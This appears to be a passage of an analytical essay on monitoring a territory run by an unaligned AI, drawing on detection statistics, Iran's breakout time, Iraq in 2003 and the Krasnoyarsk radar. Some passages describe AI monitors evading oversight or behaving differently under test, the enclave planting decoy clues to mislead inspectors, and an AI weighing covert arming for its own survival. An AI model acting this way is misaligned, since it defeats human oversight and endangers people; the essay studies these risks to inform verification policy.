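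Parts of this have precedents. In 2014 the international test-ban organisation ran an exercise in Jordan in which inspectors searched an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a fictional underground nuclear explosion. It tested their equipment and procedures, but a single search can't establish a detection rate. American airport security has run more covert tests. In 2015 news outlets reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts.

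Estimating the detection rate reliably takes many trials. If monitors found 18 of 20 mock programmes (90%), their true detection rate could easily be as low as 72%. To show with 95% confidence that it detected at least 98% of programmes, the majority would need 149 trials without a miss, or 236 with one. It could probably run that many if most consisted of made-up data, but not if each required a working imitation of a factory.

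Exercises can also show whether different sensors miss the same programmes. Suppose satellites and power meters each miss 20% of the mock programmes. If their failures were independent, about 4% of the programmes would escape both. If 15% escape both, the sensors share a weakness, and the majority should buy a different kind of sensor before buying more of either.

The greatest weakness of these exercises is that the designers can hide a programme only in ways they have thought of. Suppose monitors find 98% of the mock programmes, but there is a 30% chance that the enclave would use a method that nobody on the majority's side has imagined and no sensor would detect. The chance of detecting a real programme would then be about 69%. The majority could reduce this weakness by using many design teams with different AIs and paying well for any mock programme that escapes detection.

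If the enclave learned which mock programmes the monitors had caught in exercises, it would know which methods to avoid, so the majority would have to guard the results closely. Researchers have also found that some AI models can notice when people are testing them or evade systems meant to watch them. An AI monitor with hidden aims might therefore do well in exercises and then ignore the real programme.

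### The case for the finder and the case for the hider

People have argued for years about whether better technology will let one country find all of another's nuclear weapons and destroy them in a first strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says that China and Russia can disperse missiles on mobile launchers, so an attacker would have to track every one in real time and destroy them all within minutes. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that a country with a large technological lead could probably succeed in a first strike, but could not be certain enough of success to risk one.

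Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more sceptical. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they accept that AI could help combine sensor data and recognise missile launchers' movements. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and launchers can use decoys, camouflage and tunnels or move at night.

The majority has to find only one part of the programme, which makes its task easier in one respect than that of an attacker who must find all of a country's nuclear forces. If there are 20 hidden sites, an attacker with an independent 90% chance of finding each has only a 12% chance of finding them all. A monitor with just a 20% chance of finding each has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The conclusion that nuclear forces will stay hidden therefore doesn't automatically apply to a covert weapons programme.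 The monitor's advantage shrinks as the number of sites falls, and if everything fits in one building, the monitor has only a 20% chance of finding it.

In the nuclear debate, people usually worry that the finder has the better AI. In the enclave, the hider might have it instead. If a hider can survive against a superior finder, it should do even better against an inferior one.

The case for the finder is therefore strongest if the majority's AIs are at least roughly as capable as the enclave's. They could then foresee most of the enclave's methods and find most of the same gaps. The majority's greater numbers would make up for what its AIs missed, at least against a programme large enough to leave many traces. On this view, whether concealment succeeds depends on effort, and the majority can put in more than the enclave if it chooses to.

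Those who think the hider has the advantage argue that detection remains difficult even for a very intelligent finder. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog, the report argues that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, and that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

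The point about missing information is strong, however large the gap in ability. The mathematical point is weaker than it sounds, because a monitor needs a lead worth following, not a perfect reconstruction of everything in the enclave. Finding the best delivery route is also NP-hard, but delivery companies plan routes every day because a good answer is usually enough. Geist and Blumenthal's better argument is that any method of combining data depends on assumptions, and wrong assumptions will mislead even a superintelligent AI.

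A moderate lead for the enclave's AI could matter more than its size suggests. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that contain traps, in which a move looks good to a player who doesn't think far enough ahead. If a trap closes on the seventh move, a player who looks six moves ahead will fall into it, while one who looks eight ahead will avoid it. For example, the enclave might leave clues to a minor violation so that inspectors concentrate on the wrong district. Its advantage would then appear suddenly, when its AI could first plan further ahead than the majority's.

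If the enclave's AI were far ahead, most of the majority's methods could fail. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design verification methods now that would withstand superintelligent AI, which might break cryptography or find new ways to make chips. Random searches and limits on mass and energy would be the most reliable, because they don't require the majority to outthink its opponent. But a superintelligent AI might need less material and power to build something dangerous, so even a perfectly enforced limit could be too high.

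With 99% of the world's resources, the majority should be able to build a more capable AI than the enclave's, but it might hold back if it couldn't be sure that such a system would stay aligned. It would also have trouble measuring the capability gap, because it could test its own AIs but would see only what the enclave's AI chose to show.

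## When development is faster than the inspection cycle

A majority that can't measure the ability of the enclave's AI also can't predict how quickly that AI could finish a weapon, or how much time there would be to stop it.

### The timing condition

The majority can stop a weapon if

detection + decision + action < time from the first detectable sign to a usable weapon.

Suppose 24 months pass between the first sign that outsiders could detect and a usable weapon. If the majority takes 12 months to detect the programme, six to decide what to do and three to act, it finishes in 21 months, with three to spare. If the enclave's AI does the same work ten times faster, the 24 months become 2.4. The majority would then be too late even if it detected the programme on the first day, because it would still need nine months to decide and act.

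In this example, the majority fails if the enclave works just 15% faster. Better concealment has the same effect, since an enclave that hid the first half of the programme would leave the majority 12 months instead of 24.

A fast programme can also start and finish between inspections. If inspectors come once a year and the programme is detectable for 2.4 months, there is a 20% chance that a visit falls within that period. If the majority then needs a month to respond, the visit has to come in the first 1.4 months, and the chance drops to 12%.

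### Which delays AI could shorten

The majority would have AI too, but AI can't shorten all of the majority's delays. Suppose that analysts spend nine of the 12 months for detection comparing images and records, and the other three waiting for a visit and testing samples. AI could cut the nine months to almost nothing. Of the six months for the decision, perhaps one is spent preparing the evidence, which AI could also do quickly, and five getting governments to agree. The three months of action are mostly physical, whether the majority is waiting for the enclave's supplies to run out, moving forces or manufacturing vaccines. AI would therefore cut the total from 21 months to about 11.

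Parts of the enclave's work are also slow. If design takes 12 of its 24 months and building and testing take the other 12, doing the design ten times faster cuts the total to 13.2 months, and the majority still has about two months to spare. But if building and testing take only six of the 24 months, the total falls to 7.8 months and the majority is more than three months late.

The figures are invented, but the comparison would be much the same with real ones. Once both sides have good AI, the side that spends less time on things AI can't speed up will probably win. For the majority, the slowest of these is reaching political agreement, which a territory with a single ruler doesn't need.

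### Iran's breakout time

Iran's nuclear programme is a well-measured case of a shrinking margin. *Breakout time* is the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Producing a finished bomb would take longer. Negotiators in effect applied the timing condition in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, who wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response".

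The earlier estimates in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), and the last two are American government estimates that the Congressional Research Service collected.

| When | Breakout time | What Iran had |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Over 10,000 basic centrifuges running, and about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20% |
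| Under the 2015 agreement | About 12 months | At most 5,060 basic centrifuges enriching, and 300 kg of gas at 3.67% |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Over 6,100 basic centrifuges, and 1,088 kg of uranium at 2% to 4.5% |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Uranium enriched to 60%, which it had been making since April 2021 |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | About 409 kg of uranium at up to 60% |

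Iran's breakout time fell more than fiftyfold in about six years, mostly in the first three. The main reason is that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90%, so a country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done most of the work. Iran could also enrich faster without adding centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in December 2024 Iran began feeding 20% instead of 5% enriched uranium into two groups of centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Fordow's output of 60% enriched uranium rose to over 34 kg a month, or a significant quantity about every five weeks.

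Over the same years, Iran reduced what inspectors could see. It ended their right to daily access at its enrichment plants in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had them remove the monitoring equipment installed under the agreement. The majority in the example would face the same problem if the enclave worked faster while detection slowed.

Experts disagreed about whether inspectors would still have caught a breakout. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argues that they would have, because they visited the enrichment plants regularly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) warned that they might not have detected it promptly if Iran had delayed their access. These views are largely compatible. Inspectors would probably have noticed, but if they had noticed on the fourth day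 of a one-week breakout, governments would have had three days to decide and act. The IAEA's own goal was to detect diversion of this material within a month.

An incident at Fordow shows how long it can take to interpret a sign. In January 2023 inspectors found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Dust samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023), the agency kept asking Iran for a more credible explanation. This questioning took longer than the one week that an American official had estimated for a breakout ten months earlier.

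Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon. When the 2015 agreement was negotiated, American intelligence thought this would take about a year and could be done alongside enrichment. Just before the June 2025 strikes, the American estimate for a complete bomb was three to six months, according to a Reuters report relayed in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*. The time to a usable weapon had therefore fallen much less than the breakout time. But the Arms Control Association notes that weapons work is harder to detect, and experts disagreed about whether Iran had begun it. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report*, claimed that Iran was secretly making steady progress. American intelligence judged the same month that Iran was not building a weapon.

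A short breakout time is not evidence that a country has decided to build a bomb. Iran's breakout time had been short for more than a year before the strikes, and no government had published evidence that Iran had decided to build one. Breakout estimates also assume that a country will use its declared plants, but the American government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

### How much faster AI makes research

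Ordinary engineering shortened Iran's breakout time. There is no good public measurement of how much AI would speed up a weapons programme, and the closest evidence is about AI research.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. The model also fell below the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it covers AI research, not weapons. It is only mildly reassuring about timing, because a speed-up far short of double would defeat the majority in the example.

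A more detailed estimate comes from economists and researchers led by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in their model it happens if

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1.

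The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Efficiency here means how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability. The three terms are:

- The return to research, which is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year.
- The extra research effort that results when AI improves by one point on the index. This is the term nobody has measured well.
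- The points gained from better efficiency, which are about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement.

The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6.

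Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true product may be lower. But the figure is an average over a period when the effect was growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. An estimate for the most recent months alone might be closer to the threshold, and the paper doesn't rule out crossing it soon.

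None of this measures work on weapons. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up first the tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cyber weapons would therefore probably benefit earlier than weapons that need flight trials or living cells. They also show why speeding up one part of a process may achieve little. If two necessary steps take equal resources and AI reduces one to nothing, the whole process is only twice as efficient. They apply this to training AI models, but the arithmetic would be the same for a weapon that requires both computer and laboratory work.

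### Evidence from a biology laboratory

The best experiment on the laboratory step was an eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

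Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Those with AI did better at some of the work. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

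The trial supports the idea that laboratory skill is a bottleneck, and that high scores on biology tests don't remove it. But so few people finished that it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. It also tested 2025 models helping beginners, whereas an unaligned AI able to run a territory would presumably make fewer mistakes and would not depend on beginners to carry out its instructions. Its limits would be the dexterity of its robots and the time that cells take to grow, neither of which the trial measured. Anthropic already treats Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, despite results like this.

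### A small share may not stay small

Faster research could also increase the enclave's share of the world's resources. Suppose an enclave starts with 1% and doubles its resources every year, while the majority's grow by 5%. The enclave would have about 20% of the total after five years and 48% after seven. If the majority had planned its monitoring for a small territory, it would by then be monitoring one with nearly as many resources as the majority itself.

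Cunningham and colleagues warn that under rapid acceleration, even a fairly small lead in technical skill could become a large gap in power. Their warning is about companies and countries, but it applies to an enclave too. When AI raises output, the extra income can buy more chips, which improve the AI further. This process might also face fewer obstacles in an enclave. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a territory without residents would have no such opposition.

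Still, the majority would be running the same process with far more chips. The enclave could catch up only if it had a better method or if the majority held back its own AI out of caution.

### Lists that go out of date

An agreement that lists forbidden machines and materials is accurate when the two sides sign it, but becomes less accurate with each discovery of a new way to build weapons. Suppose negotiators revise the list every two years, and research produces one dangerous new method every ten years. Each new method then stays off the list for a year on average, so the list is incomplete about a tenth of the time. If research runs ten times faster, a new method appears every year, and the list is missing one method on average.

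The majority could revise the list more often, but both sides would have to agree to each change, and the enclave would have a reason to delay. The majority could also limit what the enclave produces instead of its equipment. A limit on one type of centrifuge becomes too loose when somebody designs a better one, while a limit on enriched uranium still works however the enclave makes it. This is harder for biological weapons, which have no single product in common. A rule permitting only approved machines would also cover new designs.

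### Continuous monitoring

Permanent cameras and sensors remove the wait for the next visit. Inspectors who visit monthly have a 23% chance of arriving during a one-week breakout, whereas a working sensor on the pipes could report a change in enrichment within hours. Money need not be an obstacle, since the IAEA estimated in 2025 that checking all of Iran's commitments under the 2015 agreement, together with its additional protocol, would cost €10.4 million a year.

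Continuous monitoring works only in places the majority knows about, and it does not shorten the time the majority needs to decide and act. It also depends on the host's continued consent, which Iran withdrew. A sensible agreement would treat the removal of a sensor as an alarm in itself, but the majority would then have to respond to the removal as quickly as to a weapon.

### Caps on inputs and growth

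Caps on resources lengthen the time the enclave needs to develop a weapon, which helps however slowly the majority acts. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium. A similar agreement could limit the enclave's chips, electricity and machine tools, and also how fast each may increase. If a cap held the growth of the enclave's resources to 10% a year while the majority's grew by 5%, the enclave would take about 15 years to go from 1% of the world's resources to 2%.

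Such caps become less effective as a country gains knowledge, because that knowledge can't be taken away. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* raised the concern that what Iran had learned from advanced centrifuges and 60% enrichment could make a one-year breakout time impossible to restore. American officials later agreed that even if Iran had returned to all the old limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year.

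The same thing could happen much faster with chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a task to a third every year, an enclave limited to 10,000 chips could do after three years what would have taken 270,000 at the start. To keep the enclave's abilities steady, the majority would have to reduce the cap to about 370 chips. This rate is probably too pessimistic, since AI companies achieved it while tripling their research effort every year, which a capped enclave could not do. But the enclave could copy any methods that the majority published.

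The long-run effect of a cap on chips depends on the strength of the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Below their threshold, progress slows once inputs stop growing, so a cap works better the longer it lasts. Above it, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips. They also cite evidence that most improvements in AI methods have helped mainly at large scale. If this is true of AI methods in general, a small stock of chips limits what better methods can achieve. But researchers may have found such methods only because their supply of chips kept growing, and an enclave with few chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

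### Alarms at earlier steps

The majority can also gain time by treating a step towards a weapon as a violation, instead of waiting for the weapon. In the first example, an alarm 12 months earlier would raise the margin from three months to 15. For a nuclear weapon, the earlier step could be enriching uranium above a few per cent. For a pathogen it could be an unregistered laboratory, and for drones it could be a stock of engines larger than any civilian order would need. A software attack involves few such steps, because an enclave can write it with the same tools it uses for everything else.

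Iran's case shows that an early alarm can work and still fail to prevent what follows. The limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement were alarms of this kind. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019, when its breakout time was still close to a year, and IAEA inspectors reported it more than two and a half years before an American official put the breakout time at as little as a week. Governments had plenty of warning but could not agree on how to respond. The United States had already left the agreement, and Iran said it would return to the limits if it got relief from sanctions.

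Faster development forces the majority to set its alarm at an earlier step, and earlier steps have more innocent explanations. To get 21 months of warning from an enclave that works ten times faster, the majority would need to set the alarm at a step that used to come 210 months, or more than 17 years, before a weapon. Even if AI cut the majority's response time to 11 months, the alarm would have to be at a step that used to come about nine years before a weapon. Few countries nine years from a weapon are doing anything that looks different from building up a chemical industry or training engineers.

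## Judging the evidence and deciding whether to act

The earlier the signs that trigger the majority's alarm, the more often a harmless chemical plant or training course will set it off. The majority then has to estimate the probability that an alarm is real and decide whether it is high enough to justify cutting off the enclave's supplies or bombing it.

### From a signal to a probability

Suppose software divides satellite images of the enclave into a million tiles and checks each one for a hidden weapons plant. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tiles, which comes to about 1,000 false alarms. If there is one real plant and the software flags it, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. An analyst who thinks a flagged tile is 99.9% certain to contain a plant is ignoring the *base rate*, the share of all tiles that contain one.

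A further check can remove most of the false alarms if its errors differ from the software's. A heat scan that cleared 99% of the harmless tiles and kept the real one would leave about ten tiles, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. If the scan and the software tended to wrongly flag the same buildings, many more would remain.

The majority can reason in the same way about whether the enclave as a whole is building a weapon. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

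odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the enclave is guilty than if it is innocent. Suppose the majority initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the enclave is guilty, or odds of 1 to 19, and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds of guilt become 10 to 19, or about 34%, so the enclave is still almost twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

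The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The same evidence would raise a 1% suspicion to only 9%, but a 20% suspicion to 71%. Two officials could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to act. No AI has ever held an enclave, so there are no past cases for checking which official's starting figure was right.

If a second piece of evidence is also ten times as likely with a covert weapons program as without one, and is independent of the first, it would raise the probability of a program from 34% to 84%. If both pieces came from the same informant, the second might add nothing.

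A refusal to admit inspectors is much weaker evidence. If a guilty enclave would refuse a visit 90% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a refusal raises a 5% probability of guilt to about 7%. Agreeing to the visit should lower the same 5% to about 1%, even before the inspectors arrive. An analyst who counts refusal as evidence of guilt therefore can't consistently dismiss agreement as a trick.

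### When finding nothing counts

A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no weapons programme, unless the search could not have found one. If a search had a 90% chance of finding an existing programme, finding nothing should lower a 5% suspicion to about 0.5%. If it had only a 20% chance, the suspicion should fall to 4%.

Finding no large reactor should therefore reassure the majority far more than finding no pathogen laboratory after an equally long search. Searching the same places again adds little, because whatever hid a programme the first time would probably hide it again. The reassurance also fades with time. If the enclave has a 5% chance of starting a programme in any year, then a year after the search the probability that it has one will be back above 5%.

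An official who starts out nearly certain of the enclave's guilt needs much more evidence to be persuaded otherwise. If the official is 90% sure, and a search with a 90% chance of detecting an existing weapons program finds nothing, they should still be 47% sure. A second, independent and equally sensitive search that also finds nothing should lower that to about 8%.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Before the 2003 war, American intelligence agencies gave too much weight to Iraq's suspicious behaviour and too little to searches that found nothing. In a joint estimate in October 2002, they stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, had resumed producing chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them. Most also judged, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade.

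UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, was led by Hans Blix and looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear weapons work.

In January 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) quotes him as saying that they should be able to give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no such programme, given sustained Iraqi cooperation. By mid-February, Blix's teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far* reports that they had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions.

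Blix didn't claim to have cleared Iraq. "As before, we do not know every cave and corner," he said, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). He also reported a violation, since experts had concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 km.

On 7 March, Blix told the Council that Iraq had become more cooperative since the end of January and had accepted that it must destroy these missiles (United Nations, 2003). He thought the remaining work would take months. ElBaradei still saw no sign of a nuclear programme and reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors left on 18 March, after overseeing the destruction of 50 missiles, and the invasion began the next day.

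The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. The group found no stocks of biological weapons, no mobile plants for making biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry, concludes that the intelligence agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles.

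The analysts' initial suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and could not account for weapons it had once declared. But Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991 without keeping proof that inspectors would accept. Missing records were therefore about as likely whether or not Iraq still had the weapons, so they should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

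Iraq's evasion was also ambiguous, because even a disarmed Iraq had reason to conceal information. Coe and Vaynman count Iraq among the cases in which monitoring threatened the security of the monitored state.

The WMD Commission found that analysts went from suspecting that Iraq had weapons to presuming it, and in effect demanded proof that it did *not*. Some took contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. For example, Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes that could have been used in centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were for rockets.

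An earlier mistake had made the analysts more suspicious and determined not to miss a programme again. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. By 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but without firm evidence they couldn't tell whether it had started.

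The sources were also poor. One of them, not the defector Curveball, was already known to be a fabricator, yet his claims still reached the October estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. The commission suggests requiring agencies to recall every report from a source they find to be lying. It also warns that daily briefings on one subject seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source. Britain had similar trouble. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, repeats a finding that British intelligence judged an account of glass spheres filled with poison gas credible, while noting how closely the spheres resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

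Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, was puzzled that neither country's agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was at last cooperating and inspectors were still finding nothing. By Bayes' theorem, for example, an analyst who was 60% sure that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and who thought inspectors had an 80% chance of finding such a programme if it existed, should have been only about 23% sure after they found nothing.

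Jervis suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped working seriously on the question. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. Both could be right, because analysts who see no point in re-examining a judgement can leave it unchanged without being pressured.

It's harder to say whether a few more months of inspections would have settled the matter. Jervis thinks inspections could never have shown definitively that Iraq had disarmed. ElBaradei was more optimistic. *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (UN News, 2003) reports his view that intrusive inspections can establish whether a country has a nuclear programme even without its full cooperation. ElBaradei was probably right about nuclear weapons, which need large plants, and Jervis was probably right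 about biological and chemical weapons.

UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that in June 2003 Blix warned against assuming that weapons existed just because Iraq hadn't accounted for them, and equally against assuming that its weapons programmes had ended.

A majority could easily repeat the Iraq mistake. An AI that had once deceived its developers would have a record like Saddam's, and analysts could attribute every clean inspection to its skill at deception. One safeguard is to make analysts write down, before each inspection, how far their suspicion will fall if inspectors find nothing. An agreement may put the burden of proof on the enclave, as the UN's resolutions did on Iraq, but that rule only determines who has to provide evidence and doesn't make guilt more likely when the evidence is missing.

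### The threshold for action

A 34% suspicion sounds too weak to justify an attack, but whether it is depends on what each mistake would cost. Let a missed weapon cost the majority 100 and a needless intervention cost it 5, and assume for now that intervention always works. If *p* is the probability that the enclave is building a weapon, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p* and acting has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). Acting is better if

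100p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%.

The 5% suspicion in the earlier example is above this threshold, so the majority would have grounds to intervene before it had any evidence. If the loss from a missed weapon were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.05%, and no inspection could plausibly reduce the suspicion below that. Anyone who treats the loss as practically infinite has therefore decided to attack, whatever inspectors find.

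The threshold rises if intervention is less reliable or more harmful. An intervention that fails half the time is justified only if the probability of a weapons program is above 9%. If a needless intervention does 50 units of harm because it starts a war, the threshold is 33%.

The calculation also leaves out the option of searching first. At a 5% suspicion, the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 4.75 from acting. Suppose a search would itself cause a loss of 0.5, find 90% of real programmes and never raise a false alarm. If the majority intervenes only when the search finds something, its expected loss is 1, made up of 0.5 from the search and 0.5 from the programmes the search misses. Searching first is much the best choice, provided that it leaves enough time to act on the result.

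### How the threshold affects the enclave

A low threshold leads to many needless interventions. Suppose the enclave has a 1% chance of starting a programme in any year, and the majority's alarm goes off in 80% of years with a programme and 8% of years without one. An alarm raises the probability of a programme to about 9%, which is above the 4.8% threshold, so the majority intervenes after every alarm. It therefore intervenes once every 11 or 12 years, and roughly ten in 11 of those interventions are needless.

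An AI running an innocent enclave can make the same calculation. Each year the enclave has an 8% chance of being attacked without cause, or 57% over ten years and 98% over fifty. Suppose any attack would destroy it, but it could get a weapon in one year and be safe from then on. Trying would carry an 80% chance of being caught and a 20% chance of getting the weapon. Complying gives the AI a 43% chance of surviving ten years but less than a 2% chance of surviving fifty, so it would do better to comply if it wanted to survive ten years and to arm if it wanted to survive fifty.

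An AI doesn't age, so it may well take the longer view. A majority that intervened on weak evidence could therefore push a peaceful enclave into building a weapon. If this raised the yearly chance of an attempt from 1% to 5%, the risk would exceed the majority's threshold for intervening at the start of each year, before any alarm went off.

A newly armed enclave would also have a reason to strike first. *On Escalation and Deterrence* (Pool, 1961) describes a view common among arms-control writers of the time, that weapons vulnerable to a first strike are the real danger because the other side is tempted to destroy them. The enclave's first few weapons would be very vulnerable. The majority would want to destroy them before the enclave could hide or multiply them, and the enclave, expecting this, might use them while it still could.

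### After detection, what?

The threshold depends on the majority having an effective response, a part of the problem that arms-control planners have often neglected. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the government's arms-control agency, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a country that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

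In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined four consequences a violator might face: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly.

Restoring the earlier balance also does little to deter cheating. If a cheat gains 10 when undetected and loses nothing when caught, it can still expect to gain from cheating even with a 98% chance of detection. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country has to leave the cheat worse off than before, and it must be willing to pay for more weapons and risk an arms race.

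Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, wrote that governments had gained many more agreements, inspectorates and sanctions in the forty years since 1961, but also had to persuade more partners to act. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. An enclave with a plague would threaten everyone, but one with short-range drones would mainly threaten its neighbours, and it could offer the rest of the majority good terms of trade to stay out of the dispute.

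The evidence also has to convince people who haven't seen all of it. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The Clinton administration had similar trouble justifying its bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. But he adds that allies sometimes find it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing a violator. By publishing its best evidence, the majority could also show the enclave which sensors to avoid.

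### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is a good test of Iklé's argument because the violation was easy to see. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country might help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Such radars take five to seven years to build and are too large to hide, so American negotiators expected plenty of warning.

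The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Although one of its two main buildings was to be over 80 m tall, American intelligence did not find the radar until July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began, perhaps because nobody had a reason to search that region.

The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Koch and colleagues point out that its design, location and direction were poorly suited to this. American agencies agreed that it broke the treaty but disagreed about its purpose. Some Defense Department officials thought it was meant to direct a missile defence, while the CIA concluded in 1986 that it mainly filled a gap in early-warning coverage. Former Soviet officials say they chose the site because building on permafrost farther north would have been difficult and expensive.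 They knew the location would break the treaty but expected the Americans to treat this as a technicality.

The United States demanded for six years that the Soviet Union demolish the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev offered to stop building it if the Americans gave up two of their own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later offered to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and the next month his foreign minister admitted that the radar was a "clear violation".

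The effort succeeded, but Koch and colleagues found that the United States had done little to threaten consequences and had tailored no response to the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with existing agreements essential for any new one, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West, and think the Soviet Union might have held out longer under a different leader.

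The Soviet government was almost certain to be caught, but this didn't deter it because it expected a mild response, and it was largely right. Six years of argument about an unfinished radar did no great harm, but six years would be far too long for most of the weapons a majority would fear. Koch and colleagues recommend working out the likely violations, and how to respond to them, before signing an agreement.

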